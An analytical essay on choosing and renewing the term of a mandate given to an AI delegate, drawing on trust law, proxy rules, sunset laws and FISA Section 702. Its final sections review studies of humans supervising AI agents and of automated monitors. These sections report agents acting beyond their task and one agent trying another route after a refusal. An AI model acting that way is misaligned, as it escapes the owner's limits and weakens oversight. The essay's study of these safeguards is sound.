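Tying a mandate's length to a task works well when the task has a clear end, like the repairs for which Steward may use another agent. Courts have accepted such terms for human representatives. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Guidance on Drafting Proxies* (2023) describes a bankruptcy case about a creditor who had used a proxy to change how a company was governed. The court explained that events, "such as the satisfaction of a judgment", can determine how long a proxy lasts.

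Most of Steward's work never finishes, though. Someone has to keep the warehouses let and insured for as long as they stand, so a term tied to that task would hardly limit the mandate. Even a definite task can stall, for instance if a roofer goes bankrupt halfway through, so a mandate for one needs a final date as well.

### The rule against perpetuities

The rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed between about 1680 and 1833, is a legal time limit based on human lives. It restricts how far into the future an owner can leave property to people who might not qualify for it. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) states the rule as requiring that a contingent future interest vest, if at all, within 21 years after the end of some life in being when the interest was created. An interest is contingent until some event settles who gets the property, and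 then it vests. A "life in being" is a person alive when the gift takes effect, which for a gift by will is the day the owner dies.

A lawyer applies the rule in four steps:

1. Fix the date on which the gift takes effect.
2. Identify the event that will settle who receives the property.
3. Look for a person alive on that date for whom it is certain that the event will happen, or become impossible, no later than 21 years after that person's death.
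4. If there is no such person, treat the gift as void from the start, however unlikely the late outcome may be.

Suppose Ruth's will puts the warehouses in trust. Her brother Daniel receives the rents for life, and the buildings then go to those of his children who reach 21. This gift is valid. Daniel is alive when Ruth dies, and each of his children will either reach 21 or die within 21 years of his death. (The rule makes allowance for a child born shortly after he dies.)

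If Ruth changes the age to 25, the gift to the children is void. Daniel might have another child after Ruth's death and die when that child is three. The child would turn 25 about 22 years later, a year too late, and nobody else alive at Ruth's death is certain to live long enough to save the gift. One share that might vest too late voids the gift to the whole group, so a daughter who was already 30 when Ruth died would lose her share too.

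The rule was notorious for making lawyers allow for remote possibilities, such as a woman of seventy having another child, or a married man leaving a widow who had not yet been born when the will took effect.

Dukeminier and Krier trace the period to landowning fathers who wanted to protect family land from incompetent sons. Judges considered this reasonable as long as the father knew the people he was judging, which limited him to living relatives. The judges later added time for the next generation to grow up, and eventually settled on 21 years.

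That reasoning applies to an AI delegate better than the period does. Ruth knows her present tenants and what her buildings need this year, but she knows nothing about the tenants of 2036. Her instructions deserve weight while they reflect knowledge of the situation they govern. For leases and share trades, that knowledge stays current for much less than a lifetime.

Lifetimes are also hard for software to use as time limits. A court can establish decades later who died and when, but Ruth's broker needs to determine today whether she is alive. The lifetimes also don't have to be those of anyone involved. According to Dukeminier and Krier, English lawyers could get a term of about 125 years by using the lifetimes of members of the royal family, and an American lawyer could do much the same with twelve healthy babies. A mandate drafted that way would probably outlast everyone who had ever dealt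 with Ruth.

### Why American states weakened the rule

Reformers first wanted to rescue harmless gifts like the one to Daniel's children. In 1947, Pennsylvania told its courts to judge a gift by what actually happened, which lawyers call "wait and see". Under this approach, the gift at 25 would survive if all of Daniel's children were at least four when he died. W. Barton Leach, a Harvard professor, began advocating it in 1952. Lewis Simes of the University of Michigan objected that general adoption would leave little of the old rule. He also worried about dead-hand control, a concern that Dukeminier and Krier called prescient fifty years later.

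In the 1980s, the drafters of a uniform state law replaced the measuring lives with a waiting period of 90 years, partly because a fixed number of years is easier to track than a group of people's lives. Twenty-four states had versions of it by 2003. Dukeminier and Krier think the change did unintended damage, because ninety is "a number and not a principle". Once legislators were debating a number, they could choose a larger one. Washington State chose 150 years and Florida chose 360.

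A cap on AI mandates could be loosened in the same way. If a statute set a one-year limit without a stated reason, an industry that wanted two years would only have to argue that two was not much more than one.

Tax did more than legal theory to end the rule against perpetuities. The federal estate tax normally takes a share of a large fortune each time it passes to a new generation. Since 1986, an exemption has let a family put a limited sum in trust and keep it and its growth free of that tax for as long as state law allows the trust to last. Cronan, in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (2023), puts the tax rate at 40 per cent and the exempt sum at just under $26 million for a married couple. By limiting how long a trust could last, the rule now also limited the tax savings, so states could compete for trust business by relaxing it.

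The old rule against perpetuities limited trusts to roughly a hundred years, according to a 2014 article by the law scholars Steven Horowitz and Robert Sitkoff, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are perpetual trusts unconstitutional (in five states)?* They report that lawyers and bankers persuaded a majority of states to allow perpetual or effectively perpetual trusts. In Nevada, supporters asked voters in 2002 to remove a ban on perpetuities from the state constitution. Voters refused by 60 per cent to 40, but the legislature then authorised 365-year trusts anyway.

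Waggoner reports that the American Law Institute called this movement ill advised in 2010 and argued, in its restatement of the law on wills and gifts, for keeping a rule that curtails dead-hand control. The practical difficulties grow over time as circumstances change, trustees have to be replaced, and beneficiaries multiply. If every descendant had two children and generations came thirty years apart, the tenth generation of a family would have 1,024 members after three centuries, all with a claim on one trust and instructions from someone none of them had met. The states' wish to attract trust business doesn't show that dead-hand control has become harmless.

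Defenders of long trusts begin with freedom of disposition, which Horowitz and Sitkoff call the organising principle of American inheritance law. They argue that if Ruth may give her warehouses away outright, she may also give them away over time, in a form that protects her family from creditors and bad judgment. Modern trustees can usually sell what they hold, so a long trust need not keep land off the market as the old family settlements did. A trust can also be made adaptable. Even Cronan, a critic, would let perpetual trusts continue if courts and trustees could modify or end them more easily.

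The last reply is also the best one for an AI delegate, but making a long mandate easy to end helps only if somebody knows the mandate exists.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson made a similar objection about laws in September 1789, while he was the American minister in Paris. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he began from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and take what it produces without owning it, so, he argued, one generation could not pass on the land burdened with debts that its successors had never agreed to.

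He then tried to calculate how long a generation could bind itself. He first imagined people who were all born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died together at 55. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. Because real generations overlap, he set the limit at the point when most of the adults alive at the time of the contract would be dead.

To find it, Jefferson used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He supposed a society in which that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. It would have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond that, and that every constitution and law "naturally expires" at the same point.

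Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations could repeal the laws they disliked. He wrote that repeal would be equivalent to expiry only if the majority could always get its way without obstruction. In practice, he argued, factions capture the legislature, bribery corrupts it, and the people cannot all assemble, so "a law of limited duration is much more manageable" than one that needs repealing. The same reasoning favors letting a mandate expire over relying on someone to revoke it.

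Jefferson's argument is stronger than the number he drew from it. Someone who turned 21 the day after a law passed would live under it for almost 19 years without having had a say, which is what Jefferson objected to. The number also depends on how long people live. His method would probably give a term of more than 30 years today, although nothing suggests that laws now stay suitable for longer than they did in 1789. The method also relies on a majority, which has no meaning when there is only one principal. If Ruth's delegate had a term equal to her median remaining life, there would be about a 50% chance of the term ending while she was still alive. Otherwise, the delegate would keep running after her death, perhaps for decades.

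James Madison replied to Thomas Jefferson in February 1790 that he admired the idea but doubted that it suited "the course of human affairs". *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* divides public acts into constitutions, laws that make lasting commitments such as debts, and ordinary laws. Madison argued that a constitution that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age brings. The renewals might also create factions that would not otherwise exist, and a missed renewal could leave the country with no government.

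He thought Jefferson was wrong about debts. The living inherit improvements that the dead made, so it is fair for them to inherit some of the cost. A war to repel an invader protects people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to pay for it.

Madison's argument about ordinary laws is his most useful for anyone designing a mandate. Most property rights depend on such laws, so if the laws had expiry dates, the rights would lapse unless legislators renewed the laws in time. Property would lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewdest speculators. Madison also replied to Jefferson that the factions and obstruction that make bad laws hard to repeal would make good laws just as hard to re-enact. Similarly, a principal too busy to cancel a delegate she no longer wants may well be too busy to renew one she wants to keep.

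Madison's own solution was tacit assent, which treats people as agreeing to an established law if they do not object. Without it, he argued, everyone who came of age would have to consent expressly to every existing law. But silence is poor evidence of assent to a mandate, as it was for Exxon Mobil's standing voting instructions, because the person who has not objected may have died.

The two disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Madison did not deny that the principle was useful in particular cases, and he said he would be pleased to see Congress adopt it to curb unfair burdens, though he had little hope that it would.

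### Fixed periods in company law and banking

Modern statutes mostly set a fixed period instead of using mortality tables. Shareholder proxies are a close comparison. A federal rule limits a proxy solicited by a public company to one meeting, and state law sets its own limits.

Many states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state company law. Under its rule, which appears in Vermont Statutes' *Proxies* and is also published by the New Hampshire General Court, a proxy appointment is valid for 11 months unless the form expressly provides for longer. California also uses 11 months, and National Law Review's *For How Long Is That Proxy Valid?* attributes the length to companies usually collecting proxies for annual meetings. This ties the term to how often decisions are made, which is a better reason than most terms have, and means that a proxy signed for this year's meeting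 will normally have expired by the next one.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has looser rules. Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* bars the use of a proxy more than three years after its date, "unless the proxy provides for a longer period", and sets no maximum for that longer period. Shareholders can also place their shares in a voting trust for any period they agree on.

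These limits are defaults, so they protect people who sign short forms without thinking about duration, but they do little for people who sign a form that someone else has drafted to last. In the case that Richards, Layton & Finger describe, the court accepted that a proxy could expire on the latest date the law permits. Delaware law sets no latest date, so a proxy with those words might never expire. A company that sells AI delegates could just as easily put "ten years" in its standard terms.

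A hard limit prevents that. In California, a nonprofit corporation's proxy lasts 11 months by default and can never last more than three years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, wrote a stricter rule for open banking, in which people let an outside company, such as a budgeting app, collect data from their bank accounts.

Under the CFPB's *Third party obligations*, a company may collect a customer's data for at most one year after her latest authorisation, or for less time if the service reasonably needs less. To continue beyond a year, it must obtain a new authorisation by the anniversary. If the customer does nothing, the company must stop collecting her data. It must also stop using and keeping the data it already has, except where that is still reasonably necessary for the service she requested.

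| Authority | Term if the document names none | Longest term allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy under the Model Act | 11 months | No fixed limit |
| Proxy in a Delaware company | 3 years | No fixed limit |
| Proxy in a California nonprofit | 11 months | 3 years |
| Access to consumer bank data under the CFPB rule | At most 1 year | 1 year |

The data rule would be the closest American law comes to compulsory renewal for software that acts on someone's accounts, but it is not effectively in force. Banks sued the day the CFPB finalised it in October 2024. A year later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky postponed its deadlines and barred the agency from enforcing it (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Just after the original first deadline of 1 April 2026 passed, Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) described the rule as existing "on paper, but not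 in practice".

The CFPB now wants to replace it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency sent a new proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations, without making the contents public. Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026) reports that the review was still under way in October, and the existing text was still part of the regulations.

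The banks' four main arguments concerned data security, fees, the deadlines, and whether the statute lets outside companies demand the data at all, rather than the one-year limit. The court thought the banks would probably win the argument about outside companies. The statute gives access to a consumer's "agent, trustee, or representative", and the judge read "representative" in light of the first two words, which both describe people with a duty of loyalty. If other courts agree, a company running an AI delegate might have to accept such a duty before it could claim any right to a customer's data.

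A year is also long for some of Steward's powers. A forgotten budgeting app that keeps reading someone's bank account invades her privacy, but it can't sign a lease for her, as Steward can. Proxies and data access can suggest a range for a mandate's term, but not how to choose within it.

### A model for choosing the term

The following model, which is original to this reference, balances the cost of renewing a mandate against the cost of leaving an unsuitable one in place. Let *T* be the term in years and *c* the cost of one renewal, mostly the renewer's time. A mandate is renewed 1/*T* times a year, so renewing costs *c*/*T* a year.

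A mandate goes stale when the principal would no longer grant it as it stands, because her wishes or circumstances have changed or because she has died. Let this happen at a rate of *h* a year, and let a stale mandate lose *L* dollars a year until the next renewal. If *hT* is small, the chance that a mandate goes stale during one term is about *hT*. The change is equally likely to come at any point in the term, so a stale mandate runs for *T*/2 years on average before someone catches it. The expected loss is therefore *hT* × *LT*/2 per term, or *hLT*/2 per year. The total yearly cost is

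*c*/*T* + *hLT*/2.

A longer term reduces the first part and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −*c*/*T*² + *hL*/2 = 0, so the best term is

*T* = √(2*c*/(*hL*)).

Suppose each renewal takes $50 worth of Ruth's time, about one mandate in ten goes stale each year (*h* = 0.1), and a stale mandate loses her $10,000 a year. The best term is √(100/1,000), or 0.316 years, which is about 3.8 months. At that length she would spend about $158 a year on renewals and lose the same amount to stale mandates.

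In the model, Madison's objection adds to the cost of each renewal. If Ruth has a 20 per cent chance of forgetting each renewal, and an accidental lapse costs her $500, the expected extra cost is $100 per renewal. This raises *c* to $150 and the best term to about 6.6 months. The 20 per cent is an assumption, and a measured rate should replace it if one exists.

| Term | Yearly cost if Ruth never forgets | Yearly cost with a 20 per cent chance of a lapse |
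|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $642 | $1,842 |
| 3 months | $325 | $725 |
| 6 months | $350 | $550 |
| 12 months | $550 | $650 |

The sample mandate's three-month term would be almost ideal if Ruth were perfectly reliable. If she forgets one renewal in five, a six-month term would save her $175 a year. Monthly renewal is a poor choice in both cases, and if she forgets renewals, it costs far more than renewing once a year.

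Ruth does not need precise numbers. A term twice or half the best length raises the total cost by only 25 per cent, and because of the square root, she can misjudge *L* by a factor of four before the term is off by a factor of two. But powers with very different potential losses need different terms. If a stale bookkeeping power would lead to losses of only $400 a year, its best term without lapses would be about 19 months, so it makes little sense to renew it every time Ruth reviews the power to trade.

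Jefferson's method does badly by comparison. He set the term to end when half of those who had agreed would have died. The equivalent for Ruth is to end the term when her mandate has a 50% chance of having gone stale, which at *h* = 0.1 is after about 6.9 years. A term that long would cost her nearly $2,800 a year, because the method leaves out how much money a stale mandate loses and how cheap it is to check.

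The formula relies on several assumptions that may not hold:

- **Staleness arrives at a steady rate.** Much of it comes on dates that Ruth can foresee, such as the end of a big tenant's lease, and a renewal just after such a date is worth more than one at a regular interval. The rate may also rise as she gets older.
- **The chance of forgetting does not depend on the term.** People may be more likely to miss a task that comes up once a year than one they do every month, which would favour somewhat shorter terms.
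- **The principal bears the losses.** If Ruth sets the term herself, she may leave out what a stale mandate costs her tenants or her heirs, and so choose one that is too long.
- **Each renewal catches every stale mandate.** This is nearly true of death, provided that nobody can renew in Ruth's name, but it is doubtful for a slow change in her circumstances. If reviews catch only half of the stale mandates, the best term without lapses falls from 3.8 months to about 2.2. That advice backfires if more frequent reviews are also more careless.

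The model is most misleading about rare disasters. Suppose a stale mandate usually causes no loss but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying $1 million of property. The average loss is $1,000 a year, and with the original renewal cost and no lapses, the formula gives a term of one year. The average is correct, but Ruth has only one set of warehouses and could not recover from losing them. A shorter term would not protect her well, since the disaster could happen in the first week after the mandate went stale. It would be safer to withhold the power that makes the disaster possible, as the sample mandate does by forbidding Steward to borrow money or sell a building.

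## Making the renewal a real review

The formula for choosing a term assumed that each renewal catches every stale mandate. If Ruth taps "renew" without reading anything, a three-month term does little more for her than confirm that she is alive. Lawmakers and regulators have had to renew powers on a schedule for half a century, and their record gives some idea of how often people examine a power before extending it.

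### What legislative sunsets achieved

In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi argued that Congress gave agencies vague powers and then stopped paying attention to them. He proposed a "tenure-of-statutes act" that would make every law creating an agency expire after five to ten years. To keep an agency, lawmakers would have to pass its statute again, knowing by then what the agency had done with it. Lowi credited Jefferson with the idea.

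Colorado was the first state to try something similar. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Regulatory Agencies, and Establishing a System for the Periodic Review* (1976) put the state's regulatory agencies on a schedule of review and termination. By 1982, 36 states had some version of a sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Such laws usually combine the threat of termination with a framework for judging an agency's past performance.

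In Colorado, a separate state office now reviews each agency before its end date and recommends whether to keep it. The legislature must then pass a bill to continue the agency, or the agency gets a year to wind up, as the Colorado General Assembly explains. In Texas, a Sunset Advisory Commission conducts the reviews and holds public hearings. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025 and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations.

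These reviews seldom abolish anything large. Colorado's first round reportedly cost more than $200,000 and ended three small boards that together spent less than $10,000 a year. Texas has abolished roughly forty agencies outright since 1977 and moved the work of about fifty more to other bodies. Most of the benefit comes from changes to agencies that survive. The Maine Wire (2022) puts the return in Texas at $18 for every dollar spent on the commission since 1985, but that figure includes savings that lawmakers might have made anyway.

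Several states gave up on their sunset laws. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, and South Carolina repealed its own in 1998. By 2014, five states had repealed theirs, and only three had never had one.

The evidence on the laws' effects is mixed. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared the fifty states and found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more than any other kind of review. But a study of Idaho by Schwartz, quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, found that rules there were "more or less automatically extended". Idaho's legislature could reject, keep or adjust a rule, but it rarely adjusted one.

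The economists Jones and Quandt may have found part of the explanation. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* describes their study, which follows the states from 1963 to 2022 and separates three kinds of sunset that earlier research had lumped together: sunsets for agencies, sunsets for rules, and sunsets that a governor runs. It compares states that adopted each kind with states that had not yet done so. According to the summary in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, sunsets work when the expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice, and otherwise become symbolic. In Idaho, for example, the same rules passed through review year after year while everyone expected them to continue. Then in 2019 the legislature adjourned without passing the annual renewal, and the governor used the lapse to drop or simplify many old rules before reissuing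 the rest.

Legal scholar Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best theoretical case for temporary laws, emphasising two advantages. Lawmakers who are unsure how a policy will work can decide again once they have seen it operate, and the legislature gains bargaining power over the executive. An agency that needs its powers renewed has a reason to answer questions. Similarly, Fernhill, the company that runs Ruth's delegate, would have a reason to show her the records in March if it needed her signature in April.

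But a deadline gives everyone who profits from a power a reason to lobby, as Madison feared in 1790. Rebecca Kysar's *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) argues that temporary tax breaks let lawmakers extract support from the same beneficiaries repeatedly. Congress introduced a research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times, often alongside dozens of other expiring breaks, before making it permanent in 2015. Renewing so many breaks so often leaves Congress little time to ask whether each one still makes sense. In Ruth's case, the lobbyist would be Fernhill, or possibly the delegate itself.

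### Section 702 at its deadline

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had both kinds of effect. It allowed intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies also collected messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners, and the FBI could search for those messages without a warrant. Most of the argument has been about this.

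Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an end date and set a new one at every renewal. Those renewals have been its main opportunity to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The April 2024 renewal made 56 changes, by the count in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). It banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and required extra oversight of searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups. It also expanded the power by requiring more kinds of companies to help with collection and allowing agencies to gather intelligence on drug trafficking.

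The biggest proposal, to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages, failed on a 212 to 212 tie in the House and by 42 to 50 in the Senate, CyberScoop's *FISA reauthorization heads to Biden's desk after Senate passage* reports. The law had only hours left when the Senate voted. One senator said any amendment was now "the equivalent of killing the bill" because several telecommunications companies had warned that they would stop complying at midnight (Congressional Record, 2024). The bill passed 60 to 34 just after the deadline, according to *Senate votes to renew spy program just after midnight expiration* (Amiri and Jalonick, 2024). The end date had made Congress spend months on the law, but it also left Congress unable to amend the law on the last night.

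FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than half of that fall came before Congress voted on the renewal, since the government counted 57,094 searches in 2023. The FBI had tightened its procedures by then, perhaps partly because it knew a vote was coming. If so, the prospect of review helped change its conduct even before the review took place.

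The 2024 renewal lasted two years. In April 2026, Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, and Congress settled for ten days, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). A second stopgap, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), moved the expiry date to 12 June. Negotiators were approaching a three-year deal with moderate reforms when President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the programme then refused to renew it, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). After months of inconclusive argument about warrants, the power lapsed because of a dispute over who would wield it. That may be a reasonable ground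 for refusing renewal. A principal might well withdraw an AI agent's mandate because an untrustworthy company has bought the agent's operator.

Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law expired on 12 June. In March, the court had reportedly approved another year of collection, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after Section 702 expired. An AI agent with year-long credentials could likewise keep acting after its authority expired, which is why Ruth's sample mandate limits Steward's logins to a day.

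Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that supporters of the section began trying in November to restore it before the new Congress took office. One plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) that lawmakers who want to pay the troops can hardly vote against such a bill because they dislike one part of it. A company could do much the same to Ruth by putting the renewal of her mandate on the page where she renews her subscription.

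### When expiry changes nothing

Congress also funds programmes after their authorisations expire. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the start of 2026. It matched 512 of them to $494 billion in funding for the year.

Most of these programmes are operating legally. An authorisation of appropriations is mainly guidance to the committees that distribute money about how much lawmakers had in mind, and the separate law that created the programme often has no end date. House and Senate rules may block funding for a programme without a current authorisation, but Congress has often waived them. The expiry date has little force because the people who want to spend the money can also waive the rules.

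This is a reason to have someone other than an AI delegate's supplier enforce the date. Ruth has to decide by 9 April if her broker stops accepting Steward's orders that day. But if Fernhill can keep Steward running "pending renewal", the date will probably become a formality within a year or two.

### Broadcasters and nuclear reactors

Licences are a closer comparison than statutes because a regulator judges each holder individually against a written standard. American broadcasting stations and nuclear reactors both need licence renewals, and their regulators almost never refuse them.

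| | Broadcasting station | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Up to eight years | Up to 40 years at first, then up to 20 at each renewal |
| Standard | The station served the public interest, with no serious violations and no pattern of abuse | Reasonable assurance that the operator will manage the ageing of important parts, plus an environmental review |
| Burden of proof | On the station in principle, but an objector must first bring specific facts that would justify a refusal | On the operator, in a detailed technical application |
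| Refusals | Well under one in a hundred | No known outright refusal on safety grounds |

The Federal Communications Commission shortened its station renewal form so much in 1981 that people called it "postcard renewal". About one station in twenty, chosen at random, still had to complete a longer form. Until 1996, a rival could apply for an existing station's frequency and argue that it would serve the public better. Congress then barred the commission from considering rivals at renewal, so the commission now judges a station only on its own record.

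The most famous refusal came from a federal appeals court, which in 1969 overturned the commission's renewal of the licence for WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. The station had a record of discriminating against Black viewers. The viewers had needed an earlier lawsuit to take part in the case, and the commission had renewed the licence over their objections. The court criticised the commission for treating them as plaintiffs who had to prove a case, and for a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee".

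Reactors get a much more thorough review, which usually takes well over a year. The operator has to list the parts that age and explain how it will inspect them, and the regulator's questions often lead to extra inspections. The review can therefore change a good deal even if the regulator never refuses a renewal. The refusal rate also leaves out owners who close a plant or withdraw an application because they expect the review to be too expensive.

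Still, a long review can rely too heavily on the applicant. In a 2007 audit of the renewal programme, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that staff reports sometimes repeated the operator's application word for word, or nearly so. Readers could not tell from these passages what the staff had checked themselves. Ruth would have the same problem if an AI delegate wrote the summary for its own renewal, and she has no technical staff to ask.

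### How people supervise AI agents

The closest evidence on AI agents is about permission for single actions, which people give far more often than they would renew a mandate. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

That figure alone does not prove they are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

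The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than Ruth would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the testers got worse over a session even though the stakes stayed equally low, and the most likely reason is fatigue.

People also respond to frequent requests by turning them off. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about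 agents and users' files, found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and that requests that gave users too little information contributed to 31. For example, someone who approves a short command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue by quietly widening what the agent may do. A long run of approvals does not show that the user has come to trust the agent. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) sometimes approved requests out of habit or because they had work to deliver. One practitioner had refused several requests, watched the agent try another route, and could no longer tell whether it respected the limit.

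*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that having people write their rules in advance helped less than one might hope. Participants could allow a category of action, forbid it, or have the agent ask each time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. The agents then carried out 148 actions beyond their task, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

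Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. Some plans must be rejected as a matter of taste, and sending one back takes little effort, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. But plans come up less often than permission requests and cover a whole piece of work, and renewals can do the same. Ruth would do better to carry out one serious review every few months than to press a button every morning.

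### A renewal procedure

The authority lease that Cyber Daily proposed for company agents includes a short review five days before the lease ends. The owner answers four questions about the agent's purpose, its permissions, the times people had to step in, and the harm it could do. The table adapts these questions to Ruth's delegate and adds the evidence and the default results.

| Question | What Ruth sees | Where it comes from | Default if she gives no clear answer |
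|---|---|---|---|
| Is the original purpose still valid? | The purpose she signed, beside a list of what she owns now | Property records and her broker | No power to sign, trade or hire continues |
| Does the agent still need every permission? | How often it used each power, for how much, and when it last did so | Her bank and broker | Powers it did not use end |
| What human interventions or exceptions occurred? | Payments the bank refused, tenants' complaints, and each time she overruled Steward | The bank, the tenants and her own messages | The power involved ends until she grants it afresh |
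| What would be the impact if the agent acted incorrectly tomorrow? | The largest loss possible under each limit, in dollars | The limits in the mandate | Each limit falls to the most Steward used during the term |

Five days is too short for Ruth, because she may need to ask a tenant what happened, or may want to keep the power to hire repair firms but lower its limit. The 30-day reminder in her mandate leaves time for that. She should also be able to change one power without ending the others, which the Senate could not do with Section 702 on the night it was due to expire.

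A power can be valuable even if Steward never uses it. Steward may go two years without needing its authority to call a plumber at night, then save a warehouse by using it. Ruth can keep such a power by writing down why she wants it. Any "always allow" rule she set during the term should appear in the file and end with the term, so that a choice she made to get through a busy afternoon does not become permanent.

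Steward should not prepare the file, and ideally neither should Fernhill, which loses a customer if Ruth says no. An accountant could do it, or a program from another company that takes its records directly from the bank and the broker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a useful precedent, an automated check that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In an early test, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A program can therefore find unusual payments for Ruth, but she should judge for herself whether she agreed to them.

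The records may also not exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems in which every important action can be reliably traced to a person, stays within the limits that person set, and can be challenged afterwards. If nobody can show how Steward used a power, that is a good reason to let the power end.

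An independent file costs money, and the model for choosing a term can show when it is worth paying for. Suppose each review catches a stale mandate with probability *p*. Besides the half term before its first review, the mandate then runs for another (1 − *p*)/*p* terms on average because reviewers miss it. With the same *c*, *h* and *L* as before, the total yearly cost is

*c*/*T* + *hLT*(1/2 + (1 − *p*)/*p*).

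At the best term, this comes to 2√(*chL*(1/2 + (1 − *p*)/*p*)).

These estimates use the earlier figures of *h* = 0.1 and *L* = $10,000 and ignore accidental lapses. If an accountant's file raises the cost of a renewal from $50 to $200 but lets Ruth catch every stale mandate, her total cost is lowest with a term of about 7.6 months, at $632 a year. A quick $50 look that catches half of the stale mandates costs less, at $548 a year, if she repeats it every 2.2 months. The two options cost the same when the quick look catches 40 per cent. If Ruth caught only 13.6 per cent, like Anthropic's testers, quick looks would cost her about $1,170 a year even at their best term, compared with $632 using the accountant's file.

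### Measuring whether the review is real

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness when renewals are frequent. If 10 per cent of mandates go stale each year, about 2.5 per cent go stale each quarter. A perfect reviewer would approve about 97.5 per cent of quarterly renewals, slightly more than the share of requests that Claude Code's users approve. With yearly renewals, the same reviewer would change or refuse nearly 10 per cent. No single refusal rate is therefore a suitable target for every renewal schedule, and any target would encourage reviewers to refuse a few mandates for show.

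A company with many delegates can measure the quality of its reviews by checking some of them again. Suppose its managers review 200 mandates and change or refuse six. An auditor then carefully examines 50 of the other 194 and finds three that the managers should have changed. That suggests about 12 mistakes among the 194, which would mean the managers caught six of roughly 18 problems, or a third. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 71 per cent, but the estimate is still more informative about the quality of the reviews than the 97 per cent approval rate.

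Ruth has one delegate, so she can't do this. She could instead arrange for her accountant to occasionally plant an error in the file, such as a power to renew the lease of a tenant who left last year. The planted power must never take effect, just as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study never ran. If she signs without noticing it, the renewal should not count, and she should go through the file again with the accountant.

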